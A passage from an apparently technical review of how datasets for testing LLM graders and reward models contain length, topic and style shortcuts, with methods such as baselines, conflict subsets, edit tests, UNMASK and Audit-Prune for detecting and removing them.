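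The researchers then tested the graders on new responses to questions from the training data, and on responses to questions the graders had never seen. They trained 18 graders, using three base models, three training methods, and responses from either weaker or stronger models. Seventeen did worse on the unseen questions. The average drop was 4.9 points and the largest was 10.2, while the one exception gained 0.6. Graders built on Mistral 24B, the largest base model, dropped the most, by an average of 6.7 points. Singh and colleagues report similar trends on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas.

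The size of the loss also depended on the training method. Graders trained only to imitate GPT-4o's correct verdicts lost 2.5 points on average. Those trained to prefer its correct verdicts over its incorrect ones lost 5.8, and those trained both ways lost 6.3.

Each of these problems has a single correct answer, which a grader may have memorized during training. A test that uses questions from the training data can therefore overstate how well the grader judges reasoning, even when every response is new.

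The unseen questions came from the same pool as the training questions, so the drop doesn't show how the graders would do on new topics. A test split with no topics in common with the training data would be harder, and the losses could well be larger.

Graders' scores also depended on which models' responses they were trained on. Graders trained on the weaker models' responses to the mathematics problems scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on stronger models' responses. At least part of this drop came from the training data, because graders trained on the stronger models' responses scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on such responses. Some of it may also have occurred because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

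### Reasoning or writing style?

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* investigates which cues a trained grader had learned. The grader rated critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, where no answer key exists. Its training labels came from LMCA, a dataset in which human experts rated critiques written by people and by language models.

The developers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, and had it rate each critique with a single digit, without reasoning first. If the model gives digit $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the rating is the average $\sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k$. Training shifted probability towards the expert's rating and, to a lesser degree, towards nearby digits, because the experts' own ratings are uncertain. Before training, the model's ranking error, which measures how often and how badly it puts two critiques in the wrong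 order, was only slightly higher without reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100).

The developers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate grader on each split. All five graders ranked the test critiques better than the untrained model did, so a lucky split is unlikely to explain the improvement. The graders closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned before each rating, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

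Most of the improvement came from poor critiques, and models had written most of those. One test split contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Author of the poor critique | Number | Average rating, untrained model | Rated 0.9 or higher, untrained | Rated 0.9 or higher, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

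The untrained model may have scored fluent, confident prose as if it were good reasoning. But the developers had also used LLM graders to filter the model-written critiques before adding them to the dataset, which tends to select weak critiques that graders overrate.

If most of the poor critiques in these data come from language models, a grader can improve its ranking by marking down anything that reads like a model's writing. To test for this shortcut, the developers ran the graders on reworded versions of the test critiques and on Mandarin translations. On the reworded critiques, the trained graders kept their advantage over the untrained model. The Mandarin results were less consistent, and on two of the five splits the trained grader did worse than the untrained model.

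The developers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they trained another grader on one split for 12 passes through the data instead of three. The table shows ranking error on that split, so lower is better.

| Language of the critiques | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Training for 12 passes instead of three lowered the grader's error by about 30% in English and 34% in Mandarin, even though the 12-pass grader learned from 262 critiques instead of 343. This supports the developers' explanation, but they ran the longer training on only one split, and the three-pass grader had already improved in Mandarin on that split.

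These tests make it unlikely that the graders had just memorised the wording of the training critiques. As the developers acknowledge, the tests can't rule out that the graders rely on cues that survive a rewrite. A reworded critique is usually about as long as the original, and it keeps the same subject, number and order of points, and kinds of objection. Translation preserves most of these too. If language models tend to raise certain stock objections, a grader could learn to mark down critiques that contain them and still pass both tests.

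A stable rating proves little. The untrained model's ratings also hardly changed when the developers reworded the critiques, even though it overrated many poor ones. Whatever misled it was probably still there after the rewording.

### Tuning the prompt instead of the weights

A developer can also fit a grader to data without changing its weights, by revising the prompt until the grader scores well on labelled answers. If those answers contain a shortcut, the developer can end up choosing a prompt that exploits it.

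*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares automatic prompt tuning with a plain rubric. For the tuning, the researchers used DSPy, software that searches for instructions and examples that reduce a grader's error on a validation set. Labelled answers were scarce, so they created synthetic ones. GPT-4.1 wrote answers meant to earn a particular score, and o4-mini marked them. The researchers kept an answer only if the mark matched the intended score and the text was not too similar to existing answers. A person then corrected any wrong labels.

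Five models graded four sets of work that experts had marked: school essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The tuned prompt did worse than the plain rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku on the biology answers, where the average error fell from 0.263 to 0.251. Some of the losses were tiny, but GPT-4o's error on the essays rose from 0.119 to 0.333, and GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests rose from 0.098 to 0.469. On the DNA logs, four of the five models had the same error, 0.188, which would happen if the tuned prompts led them all to give every log the same mark.

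Dev and colleagues suggest that the tuned prompts overfitted to the synthetic answers and failed on real ones. This is plausible, because an answer that GPT-4.1 writes badly on purpose may differ from a real bad answer in ways that are easy to spot. If the deliberately bad answers were unusually short, for example, a prompt that encouraged the grader to reward length would do well on the validation set.

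Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because a more detailed prompt can evidently make a grader much worse even when there is no validation set to overfit. Dev and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail without using the synthetic answers. On the harmful requests, errors were between 0.436 and 0.524 with the rewritten rubric, compared with 0.098 to 0.146 with the plain one.

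## How can a dataset be tested for shortcuts?

Testing a dataset for shortcuts takes five steps. The first two need only the dataset and show whether a shortcut is possible. The developer tabulates length and topic by label, then measures how well simple baselines predict the labels. The other three steps test whether a particular grader uses the shortcut. The developer compares the grader with the best baseline, checks the grader's accuracy where the shortcut fails, and edits answers to see which changes affect its verdicts.

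### Tabulate length and topic by label

Under the length model used earlier, the 400 answers would divide roughly like this.

| Length of answer (words) | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 17 | 72 | 19% |
| 100–155 | 44 | 67 | 40% |
| 156–240 | 67 | 44 | 60% |
| Over 240 | 72 | 17 | 81% |

Length bands also show differences in spread that equal medians can hide. The developer should make the same table for topic, and then one for length within each topic, because opposite length gaps in two topics can cancel out when the topics are combined. For a pairwise grader, the developer should count how often the better answer in a pair is the longer one.

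### Fit baselines on held-out data

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual way to build a partial-input baseline. Researchers cut every example down to one part of the input, then train a new model on the shortened training set and test it on the shortened test set. For a grader test set, the useful parts are the answer's length, its topic, the answer without the question, and the rubric without the answer. The topic-only baseline is the topic-majority score on held-out answers.

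An answer-only baseline, a model that sees the answer choices but not the question, can score well above chance. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, tested one on Commonsense Explanation, a set of multiple-choice questions that each give a false statement, such as "He drinks apple", and three possible reasons why it makes no sense. Without seeing the statement, RoBERTa-base, a small language model, picked the right reason 82.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The word "not" was the best single clue.

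For graders, a high answer-only score is harder to interpret, because some answers are wrong whatever the question was. A model that knows some geography can legitimately reject "The capital of Australia is Sydney" without seeing the question. A length-only baseline has no access to the answer's content, so a high score from it does indicate a shortcut.

All answers to one question should go on the same side of the training and test split. Repeatedly shuffling the labels and refitting the baseline shows how well it can score by luck. With 80 held-out answers and balanced labels, a useless baseline will often score anywhere between 39% and 61%.

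*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took these precautions with public datasets for testing graders. Its baselines used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. The table shows how often the baselines picked the preferred answer in a pair, where guessing scores 50%. It also shows their chance-corrected agreement for pairs and for single answers.

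| Dataset | Accuracy on pairs | Chance-corrected, pairs | Chance-corrected, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| *RewardBench* | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |

With shuffled labels, chance-corrected agreement on pairs never exceeded 0.026, so luck does not explain these results. Results on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of both correct and incorrect responses, were closest to chance.

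The baseline should be given answers in the same arrangement as the grader, singly or in pairs, because a cue can exist in one arrangement and not in the other. Chen and colleagues give this advice, and they also argue that testing single answers makes the datasets look much cleaner than testing pairs. Their figures don't support this as a general rule, because they compare chance-corrected agreement for single answers with plain accuracy for pairs. On the same scale, two of the four datasets look cleaner in pairs.

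*RewardBench* also shows how an attempt to control length can backfire. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers limited the length of preferred responses to keep longer ones from having an advantage. In the released data, choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. The preferred response is still longer in the other 40.3% of pairs, so the limit evidently did not apply to every pair.

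A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a baseline scores poorly on it. Suppose that acceptable history answers are long and unacceptable ones short, while the reverse is true for tax. If these four groups are the same size, neither length nor topic alone predicts the label, but a grader that sees both can label every answer correctly. Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI, the language-inference dataset. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which should be nearly useless to a person, raised the score to 74.6%. The developer should therefore test combinations of features, although nobody can test them all.

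A strong baseline is a reason to examine the grader, as the remaining steps do, but it does not prove that the grader uses the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger call such baselines "agnostic warning signs."

### Compare the grader with the best baseline

Suppose a grader labels 340 of the 400 answers correctly, or 85%. The best length rule scores 69.5%, so the grader leads by 15.5 points. But if the answers come from the five topics with different shares of acceptable answers, a program using topic and length scores 82.6%, and the grader's lead falls to 2.4 points, or about ten answers.

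The lead also depends on how much room there was. Chen and colleagues define a dataset's validation power as

$$VP = a_{\text{hum}} - a_{\text{imp}},$$

where $a_{\text{hum}}$ is the agreement that careful people reach with the labels and $a_{\text{imp}}$ is the agreement of the best baseline, both corrected for chance. If people match 95% of the labels in the example, $a_{\text{hum}}$ is 0.90. The topic-and-length program has an $a_{\text{imp}}$ of 0.65, which leaves 0.25. The grader, at 0.70, has covered a fifth of that distance.

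A small lead makes the score weak evidence of careful grading, but it isn't evidence of careless grading.

### Check accuracy on the conflict subset

The rule "acceptable if longer than 155 words" is right on 278 of the 400 answers and wrong on the other 122, which form the conflict subset. Suppose the grader is right on 95% of the first group and 62% of the second. Its overall accuracy is

$$\frac{278 \times 0.95 + 122 \times 0.62}{400} \approx \frac{264 + 76}{400} = 0.85.$$

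The respectable average therefore hides a 33-point difference. If the grader is equally accurate on both labels within each group, its verdicts divide as follows.

| Answers | Number | Graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, over 155 words | 139 | 132 |
| Unacceptable, 155 words or fewer | 139 | 132 |
| Acceptable, 155 words or fewer | 61 | 38 |
| Unacceptable, over 155 words | 61 | 38 |

The grader accepted 155 of the 200 long answers and 45 of the 200 short ones, while the human labellers accepted 139 and 61. The grader's verdicts follow length more closely than the human labels do.

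If the accuracies in the four rows stayed the same, the grader would score 78.5% on a dataset without a length gap, because half the answers would be of the kind it grades correctly 62% of the time. On a dataset where unacceptable answers were longer by the same amount, it would score about 72%.

Reporting the two halves of the conflict subset separately helps distinguish reliance on length from leniency. A grader that relies on length rejects good short answers and accepts bad long ones, while a lenient grader makes most of its mistakes on unacceptable answers, whatever their length. The subset is also small, so the 95% interval for the 62% figure runs from about 53% to 71% even if the answers are independent, and clustering by topic would widen it.

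Kavumba and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They called a question "easy" if the answer-only version of RoBERTa-base got it right in all three training runs, and "hard" otherwise. Given the full question, RoBERTa-base scored 95.0% on the 1,572 easy questions and 62.1% on the 449 hard ones, or 87.7% overall. A larger version of the model scored 98.0% on the easy questions and 79.1% on the hard ones.

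Difficulty may explain part of such a gap, as with the "Hard" inference items. A short acceptable answer may leave out a step the reader has to supply, and a long unacceptable one may contain a single error among many correct statements. New people can label both groups to check this. If their agreement with the trusted labels also drops on the conflict subset, difficulty explains at least part of the grader's drop.

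### Edit one feature at a time

Grading both the original and an edited version of the same answer removes most of this problem. Li and colleagues, whose padding test lowered the accuracy of several graders, also wrote a gentler version for JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers. In this version, a language model makes the rejected answer about 50% longer and leaves the preferred answer unchanged. The model is allowed to add redundant phrasing, more examples of points already made and elaborations of existing claims, but no new facts or conclusions.

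In the running example, the developer could pad 100 unacceptable answers that the grader had rejected. Suppose the grader accepts 18 of the padded answers, but only 5 when the developer instead rewrites the originals without changing their length. The difference of 13 percentage points estimates the effect of the added length.

The edit must not change the correct verdict, which can be hard to ensure. Chen and colleagues asked three people whether edits to scientific claims made the claims go further than their evidence. The annotators agreed almost completely that changes in formatting, tone and word order did not. They disagreed so often about two kinds of lengthening that the researchers dropped both from the study. In an early batch, the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new, and a majority thought the edit had changed how far the claim went in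 67.4% of 46 cases. Filtering out such phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but one annotator still thought describing something more precisely changed what a sentence claimed. A developer should therefore have people check a sample of the padded answers.

A grader that never changes its verdict would pass every test of this sort. For that reason, Chen and colleagues also made small edits that should change the verdict, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into "improves performance in all basins". They set the cut-offs of seven graders so that each kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the graders kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1%. (The 94.5% says nothing about length, since the lengthening edits had been dropped.)

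Editing texts can also show that a feature predicts a scoring pattern without causing it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared the scores of two Gemma graders and found that length and style best predicted which texts they would score differently. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps and had a model shorten them to about 69% of their length while keeping every technical claim and number. The gap between the graders changed by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21. Removing hedges and emphasis had no clear effect either. When the graders scored the unedited texts again, the old gaps reappeared almost exactly (a correlation of 0.93), so random variation in the scores had not hidden an effect. Length therefore predicted the disagreement without causing it. Both graders could still be biased by length, because a shared bias would leave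 the gap between them unchanged.

For reward models, the measure is the average change in reward. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a model's preference for an attribute $A$ as

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big],$$

where $x$ is a user's prompt and the two responses $y$ differ, as far as possible, only in whether they have the attribute. They call the attribute a bias if $R(A)$ is positive while Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a stand-in for human judgment, prefers the response without it. A language model proposes attributes, tests them and refines the promising ones. Survivors must then pass a stricter test on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting, so that one rewriter's habits are less likely to explain the result.

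Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the *RewardBench 2* ranking at the time. Ten of 17 candidate biases held up on a final test set. For example, on questions about political opinions, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. Some biases depended on the topic. The model scored lists higher in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, so a test on pooled topics could miss a shortcut that matters in one of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that a rewrite changes only the feature being tested.

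### UNMASK: from pattern to edit

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates much of this procedure. The software, released in August 2026, searches for patterns a developer might not have thought of.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence has more than 1.5 times as many words as the first". A second model checks that the code matches the description.
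2. The software runs every pattern on the data and tests whether it goes with a label more often than chance would allow. It corrects for the large number of tests, then repeats them on examples that it had set aside.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier still tends to predict that label. These examples are the pattern's conflict subset.
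4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by at least three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the software concludes that the classifier depends on the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MNLI, another language-inference dataset. GPT-4o generated 625 candidate patterns, and the software selected ten. BERT, a small language model trained on the data, depended on nine of them, while RoBERTa depended on six. Those six included the length pattern in step 1, which goes with the "neutral" label. Removing it lowered the models' probability for that label by about 11 points. The two models learned different sets of shortcuts from the same dataset, which no baseline could have revealed.

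The pattern with the strongest link to a label failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that models don't necessarily use a pattern as a shortcut just because it correlates strongly with a label. This example is weak because the test had only 27 edited pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was about as large as for some patterns that passed. A better example is the pattern that combines a word such as "is" in the first sentence with "no" in the second. It had 78 pairs, and removing it clearly affected BERT but not RoBERTa.

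A person who checked 100 of the edited examples found that six no longer had the correct label. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once, so the measured fall can exaggerate the effect of any one pattern. The software can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a line of code, including most that depend on topic or style.

### Length signals in RewardBench 2

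Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on *RewardBench 2*. Its "Ties" subset asks questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They describe the subset as built to be length-neutral, though the benchmark's own description of its design mentions only that the correct answers are equally valid. They found that responses in the subset were more likely to be incorrect if they were much longer than the prompt (odds ratio 2.0) or if their word count differed from the prompt's by more than three (odds ratio 1.9).

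An odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the pattern:

$$OR = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Among responses much longer than the prompt, 84% were incorrect ($p_1$). The odds ratio of 2.0 implies that about 72% of the other responses were also incorrect ($p_0$), so the signal is real but modest. The same calculation gives a much larger difference in the "Focus" subset, where three of every four responses are off-topic. There, 82% of responses over 300 words were off-topic, compared with about 42% of shorter ones.

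Ravuru and Srivastava link the finding in "Ties" to reward models' known tendency to favour longer responses. But here the longer responses are the wrong ones, so a reward model with that tendency would lose points.

The statistical tests probably overstate how certain these patterns are. The subset has only 102 questions, each with several responses, and the software divides the data by label without keeping the responses to one question together. One pattern that tested as significant was the name of a Harry Potter house, which predicts a correct response presumably because some question asked for a house. Testing other responses to the same question would confirm that pattern.

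Ravuru and Srivastava ran the editing tests only on BERT and RoBERTa, used as text classifiers. They did not test any reward model on the *RewardBench 2* data. Their results show that the dataset contains length signals, but not whether any grader uses them.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A rubric can also reveal the label. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a grader's verdicts from the rubric, without the question or the answer. They used HealthBench, where clinicians wrote criteria for responses to medical conversations, and ResearchRubrics, which has criteria for answers to research queries. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was already old by then. It decided whether responses from four other small models met each criterion.

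On HealthBench, the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on passes and on fails) ranged from 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers also beat chance on ResearchRubrics. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports an average over five rounds of cross-validation and a separate result on held-out data, and the two match to three decimal places in all 20 comparisons. That is very unlikely for separate evaluations.

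The classifiers could have predicted the grader's verdicts from the rubric because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A small model will usually fail a criterion such as "states the correct starting dose" and usually meet one such as "recommends seeing a doctor", so even a perfect grader's verdicts would be predictable from the rubric. The classifiers predicted only the grader's verdicts. If they predicted human verdicts on the same responses equally well, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

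Bagaria and colleagues tested for shortcuts with edited responses. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it, and the grader graded both.

| Grader's verdicts on the two responses | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right (the expected reversal) | 37.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |
| Criterion met by both | 21.7% |
| Criterion met by neither | 22.7% |

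Flipping a coin for each response would produce the expected reversal in 25% of pairs. A grader that used only the rubric would never reverse its verdict, but this one did so in more than half of the pairs, often in the wrong direction. About 60% of its individual verdicts were correct. It seems more likely to be doing the task poorly than relying on the rubric alone, although some responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

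In another test, the researchers kept the response and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. In most of the remaining cases, the grader marked the response as meeting neither version. These verdicts could reflect a tendency to answer "no", but they could also be correct. If a criterion requires the response to recommend an ambulance and its reversal requires it to advise against one, a response that never mentions ambulances fails both.

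## How can length differences be removed?

A developer can close a length gap by changing which answers the dataset contains, or correct for it in the analysis. The table compares five remedies. Its numbers are for the 400-answer set, with median lengths of 200 and 120 words.

| Remedy | What it costs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Sample both answers from one model | Many questions yield no usable pair | The test becomes harder for that model |
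| Write or rewrite answers to a target length | People must recheck the labels | Padding or compression becomes a new cue |
| Add short acceptable and long unacceptable answers | 156 new answers | Graders may recognise the added answers |
| Match answers by length and delete the rest | At least 156 of the 400 answers | The mix of topics and errors changes |
| Adjust the results statistically | A model of how length affects verdicts | Complete answers can lose credit they earned |

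### Sampling both answers from one model

Taking both answers from one model avoids the length gap that arises when wordier models supply most of the good answers. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each, on academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, with answers that software could check. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, then paired a correct response with an incorrect one. In the resulting 350 pairs, the correct responses averaged 562.29 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.16.

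Most questions produced no pair. Out of 1,400 exam questions, GPT-4o gave both correct and incorrect responses to only 347, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to only 233. The method also selects questions on which the source model is unreliable, so that model has trouble grading its own responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of the pairs made from its own responses. The grader saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so random guessing would score 25%. The problem comes from the method's design, not from the age of these 2024 models. A developer who builds pairs this way should avoid using them to test the model that wrote the responses.

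Tan and colleagues also had to remove a cue unrelated to length. The software sometimes marked a correct response wrong because of its formatting, and a grader could have learned to spot the odd format. They also checked the responses with GPT-4o mini and dropped those for which the two results differed.

Answers from a single model can still differ in length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. That study pooled answers to different questions, and hard questions may well produce answers that are both longer and worse. Pairing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, as *JudgeBench* does, removes any length gap caused by question difficulty.

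### Why equal averages are not enough

Correct and incorrect responses in *JudgeBench* differ in average length by 1.13 tokens. Tan and colleagues conclude that their method effectively mitigates length bias, but similar averages don't establish this. Suppose the correct response were 50 tokens shorter than the incorrect one in 90% of pairs and 450 tokens longer in the other 10%. The averages would be identical, but a grader that always picked the shorter response would be right 90% of the time. Nothing suggests that *JudgeBench* has this pattern, but a developer should count, for each subject, how often the correct response is longer.

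*RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) matched lengths only on average for one subset of 95 pairs. The pairs came from a strong model, Llama 2 Chat 70B, and a weak one, Guanaco 13B, chosen because their responses had similar average lengths (1,790 and 1,774 characters). Individual pairs can still differ a lot in length, and a grader can still use differences in style between the two models.

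For the benchmark as a whole, Lambert and colleagues aimed for preferred responses that were similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter. This design stress-tests graders that favour long answers but gives an advantage to graders that favour short ones.

### Writing to a target length

A developer can also edit the answers. In the 400-answer set, cutting every acceptable answer by 23% and lengthening every unacceptable one by 29% would bring both medians to 155 words. Since both groups have the same spread, the two length distributions would then match. But every acceptable answer would be condensed and every unacceptable one padded, so a trained grader that learned to recognise padding could label the whole dataset correctly.

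A safer method is to draw a target length for each answer at random, regardless of its label, and have the same person or model rewrite every answer to its target. Missing the target by a few words does no harm if such misses are equally common for both labels.

Rewriting can also change what an answer claims. For *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote pairs of true and false statements. The true statements had to be 7 to 10 words long. The false ones had to be 13 to 18 words long, open with a negation and contain a hedge such as "probably". In a pilot, the negation sometimes made a false statement true. For example, a sentence meant to repeat the myth that ostriches bury their heads in the sand might deny it instead.

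The researchers rewrote their instructions to prevent this, but only 131 of 240 generated pairs remained after automatic checks, deduplication and a final human check. Another model compared the restyled false statements with plain versions and flagged 40 of the 111 written under the new instructions because their meaning had shifted. In one rejected rewrite, a claim about juice cleanses in general had become a claim about people with sluggish livers. Namjoo and colleagues could keep the 40 flagged statements because the statements only needed to be false. A developer who wants to preserve a particular error would have to discard or repair them. An edit that changes only length should change the meaning less, since these statements had to meet several other requirements too.

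### Adding the missing answers

The 400-answer set has few short acceptable answers and few long unacceptable ones, but a developer can add more of both. The table uses the length bands from the dataset test.

| Length (words) | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Answers to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 17 | 72 | 55 acceptable |
| 100–155 | 44 | 67 | 23 acceptable |
| 156–240 | 67 | 44 | 23 unacceptable |
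| Over 240 | 72 | 17 | 55 unacceptable |

The result is a set of 556 answers in which a long answer is no more likely to be acceptable than a short one. But the 156 new answers can introduce another shortcut if one model writes all of them in a recognisable style. Each new short answer is acceptable and each new long one is unacceptable, so a grader that recognises the style can label all 156 correctly from their length. It can still use the old length rule on the original 400 and get 278 right. Its accuracy would be 434/556, or 78%, compared with 69.5% on the original set. A baseline given only the length or only the source of each answer would score 50% and would not reveal the problem. The new answers should include both labels at every length, even though this means writing more of them.

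Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, used this remedy for graders that handle images as well as text. Their benchmark, M-JudgeBench, has 3,712 pairs, and 1,610 of them test for length bias. Some of those pairs set a short correct answer against a long incorrect one, and others do the reverse.

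For questions that every model they tried got wrong, they wrote the correct answer themselves, typically as a bare "Final Answer: X", and paired it with a long faulty solution. These pairs are a hard test for a grader that favours detail. But the bare answer is always the right one, so a grader trained on similar pairs could learn to pick whichever answer shows no working.

Their training data are better balanced. A single search procedure writes all the solutions, exploring many lines of reasoning for each question and collecting short correct, short incorrect, long correct and long incorrect solutions. The researchers then pair correct with incorrect solutions in all four length combinations. If these are equally common, the correct solution is longer as often as it is shorter.

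### Matching answers and deleting the rest

Deleting answers avoids the risks of writing new ones. In each length band, the developer keeps every answer with the rarer label and randomly selects an equal number with the other label. This leaves 17 + 44 + 44 + 17 = 122 answers with each label, or 244 of the 400.

Narrower bands would match the lengths more closely, but they could not keep more than about 61% of the answers. For balanced labels, there is a simple ceiling on how much exact matching can keep:

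$$\text{largest share kept} = 2(1 - A),$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the best rule that uses only the matched features. The best length rule gets 122 answers wrong. Matching can keep those 122 and one counterpart for each, and no more. With $A = 0.695$ the ceiling is 61%. In practice a developer will keep somewhat less, because some answers have no counterpart of exactly the same length. Four wide bands work fairly well here. They lower the AUC of length from 0.765 to about 0.52, and the remainder comes from differences inside each band.

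The formula also shows when matching is impractical. If the labels depend on topic as in the earlier five-topic example, the best rule using topic and length is 82.6% accurate, so matching on both would keep at most 35% of the answers, or about 139.

A developer can get the same balance without deleting anything by weighting each answer by the chance that an answer of its length has the opposite label. A 300-word acceptable answer gets a weight of 0.21, and a 300-word unacceptable one gets 0.79. In this example, the weighted set is about as informative as 315 equally weighted answers, while deletion leaves 244. Weighting works for calculating a grader's accuracy, but people who download the dataset may ignore the weights.

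### Pruning by six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues developed a deletion method that handles several surface features at once. They began with an audit of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The version they used has 790 questions, each with a true and a false answer. They measured six features of every answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
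- how much it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are different from one another

A logistic regression that used these features but not the question distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. The researchers kept both answers to each question together when they split the data for training and testing.

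Negation is a bigger problem than length in TruthfulQA. True answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6, but a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Leaving out the two negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592.

Matching could not fix HaluEval QA, a dataset of correct and invented answers. The correct answers average 2.3 words and the invented ones 11.2, and a classifier using the six features reaches an AUC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4%. By the formula above, matching would therefore keep at most 11% of the answers. Without word count and the two related features, average word length and word variety, the AUC drops to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the same audit reaches an AUC of 0.971 on them.

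The pruning method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair a score for how strongly it supports the patterns that the classifier uses. For pair $i$ the score is

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar\Delta_f > 0\}.$$

Here $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the difference in feature $f$ between the pair's true and false answers, in standard deviations. $\bar\Delta_f$ is the average difference across the dataset, and $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for the feature. The last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset average and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true answer in a pair has two standard deviations more negations than the false one, and the weight for negations is 0.8. This adds 1.6 to the score, because true answers have more negations on average. If the true answer is also shorter, its length adds nothing, because true answers are longer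 on average.

1. The software removes the pair with the highest score.
2. It refits the classifier to the remaining pairs and recalculates the scores.
3. It repeats this until the AUC falls to a chosen limit.
4. It goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC above the limit.

With a limit of 0.53, 476 of the 790 pairs remained, including 89 that the last step had restored. The AUC was 0.528, with a 95% interval from 0.503 to 0.557. Refitting was essential, because scoring the pairs only once and removing them in that fixed order never brought the AUC below 0.583.

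They also tried AFLite, an older method that removes the examples that are easiest to classify using a numerical summary of their text. With 476 pairs left, it had lowered the AUC only to 0.603. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because Audit-Prune uses this same AUC to decide what to remove.

The pruning changed the mix of topics. Politics kept one pair out of 10, nutrition three out of 16 and superstitions six out of 22, while advertising kept 12 out of 13. Namjoo and colleagues describe the mix as broad, and every category kept at least one pair. A developer who removes a length gap this way should then recheck the topic tables.

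Rankings of 14 open models on the pruned set agreed well with rankings on the full set (rank correlation 0.915). Rankings on random sets of the same size agreed slightly better (0.961 on average). Some disagreement is acceptable, since a model that had gained from the surface features should fall in the ranking.

### Testing with reversed cues

Namjoo and colleagues trained small classifiers on TruthfulQA answers to see whether pruning changes what a grader learns. Each classifier used an existing language model to turn an answer into numbers, then a logistic regression to judge whether the answer was true. They tested the classifiers on the 131 pairs with the prescribed style, in which the false statement contains the negation and the hedge and is longer. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows results for six of the nine language models, with the six-feature classifier in the last row.

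| Classifier based on | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the 476 pruned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
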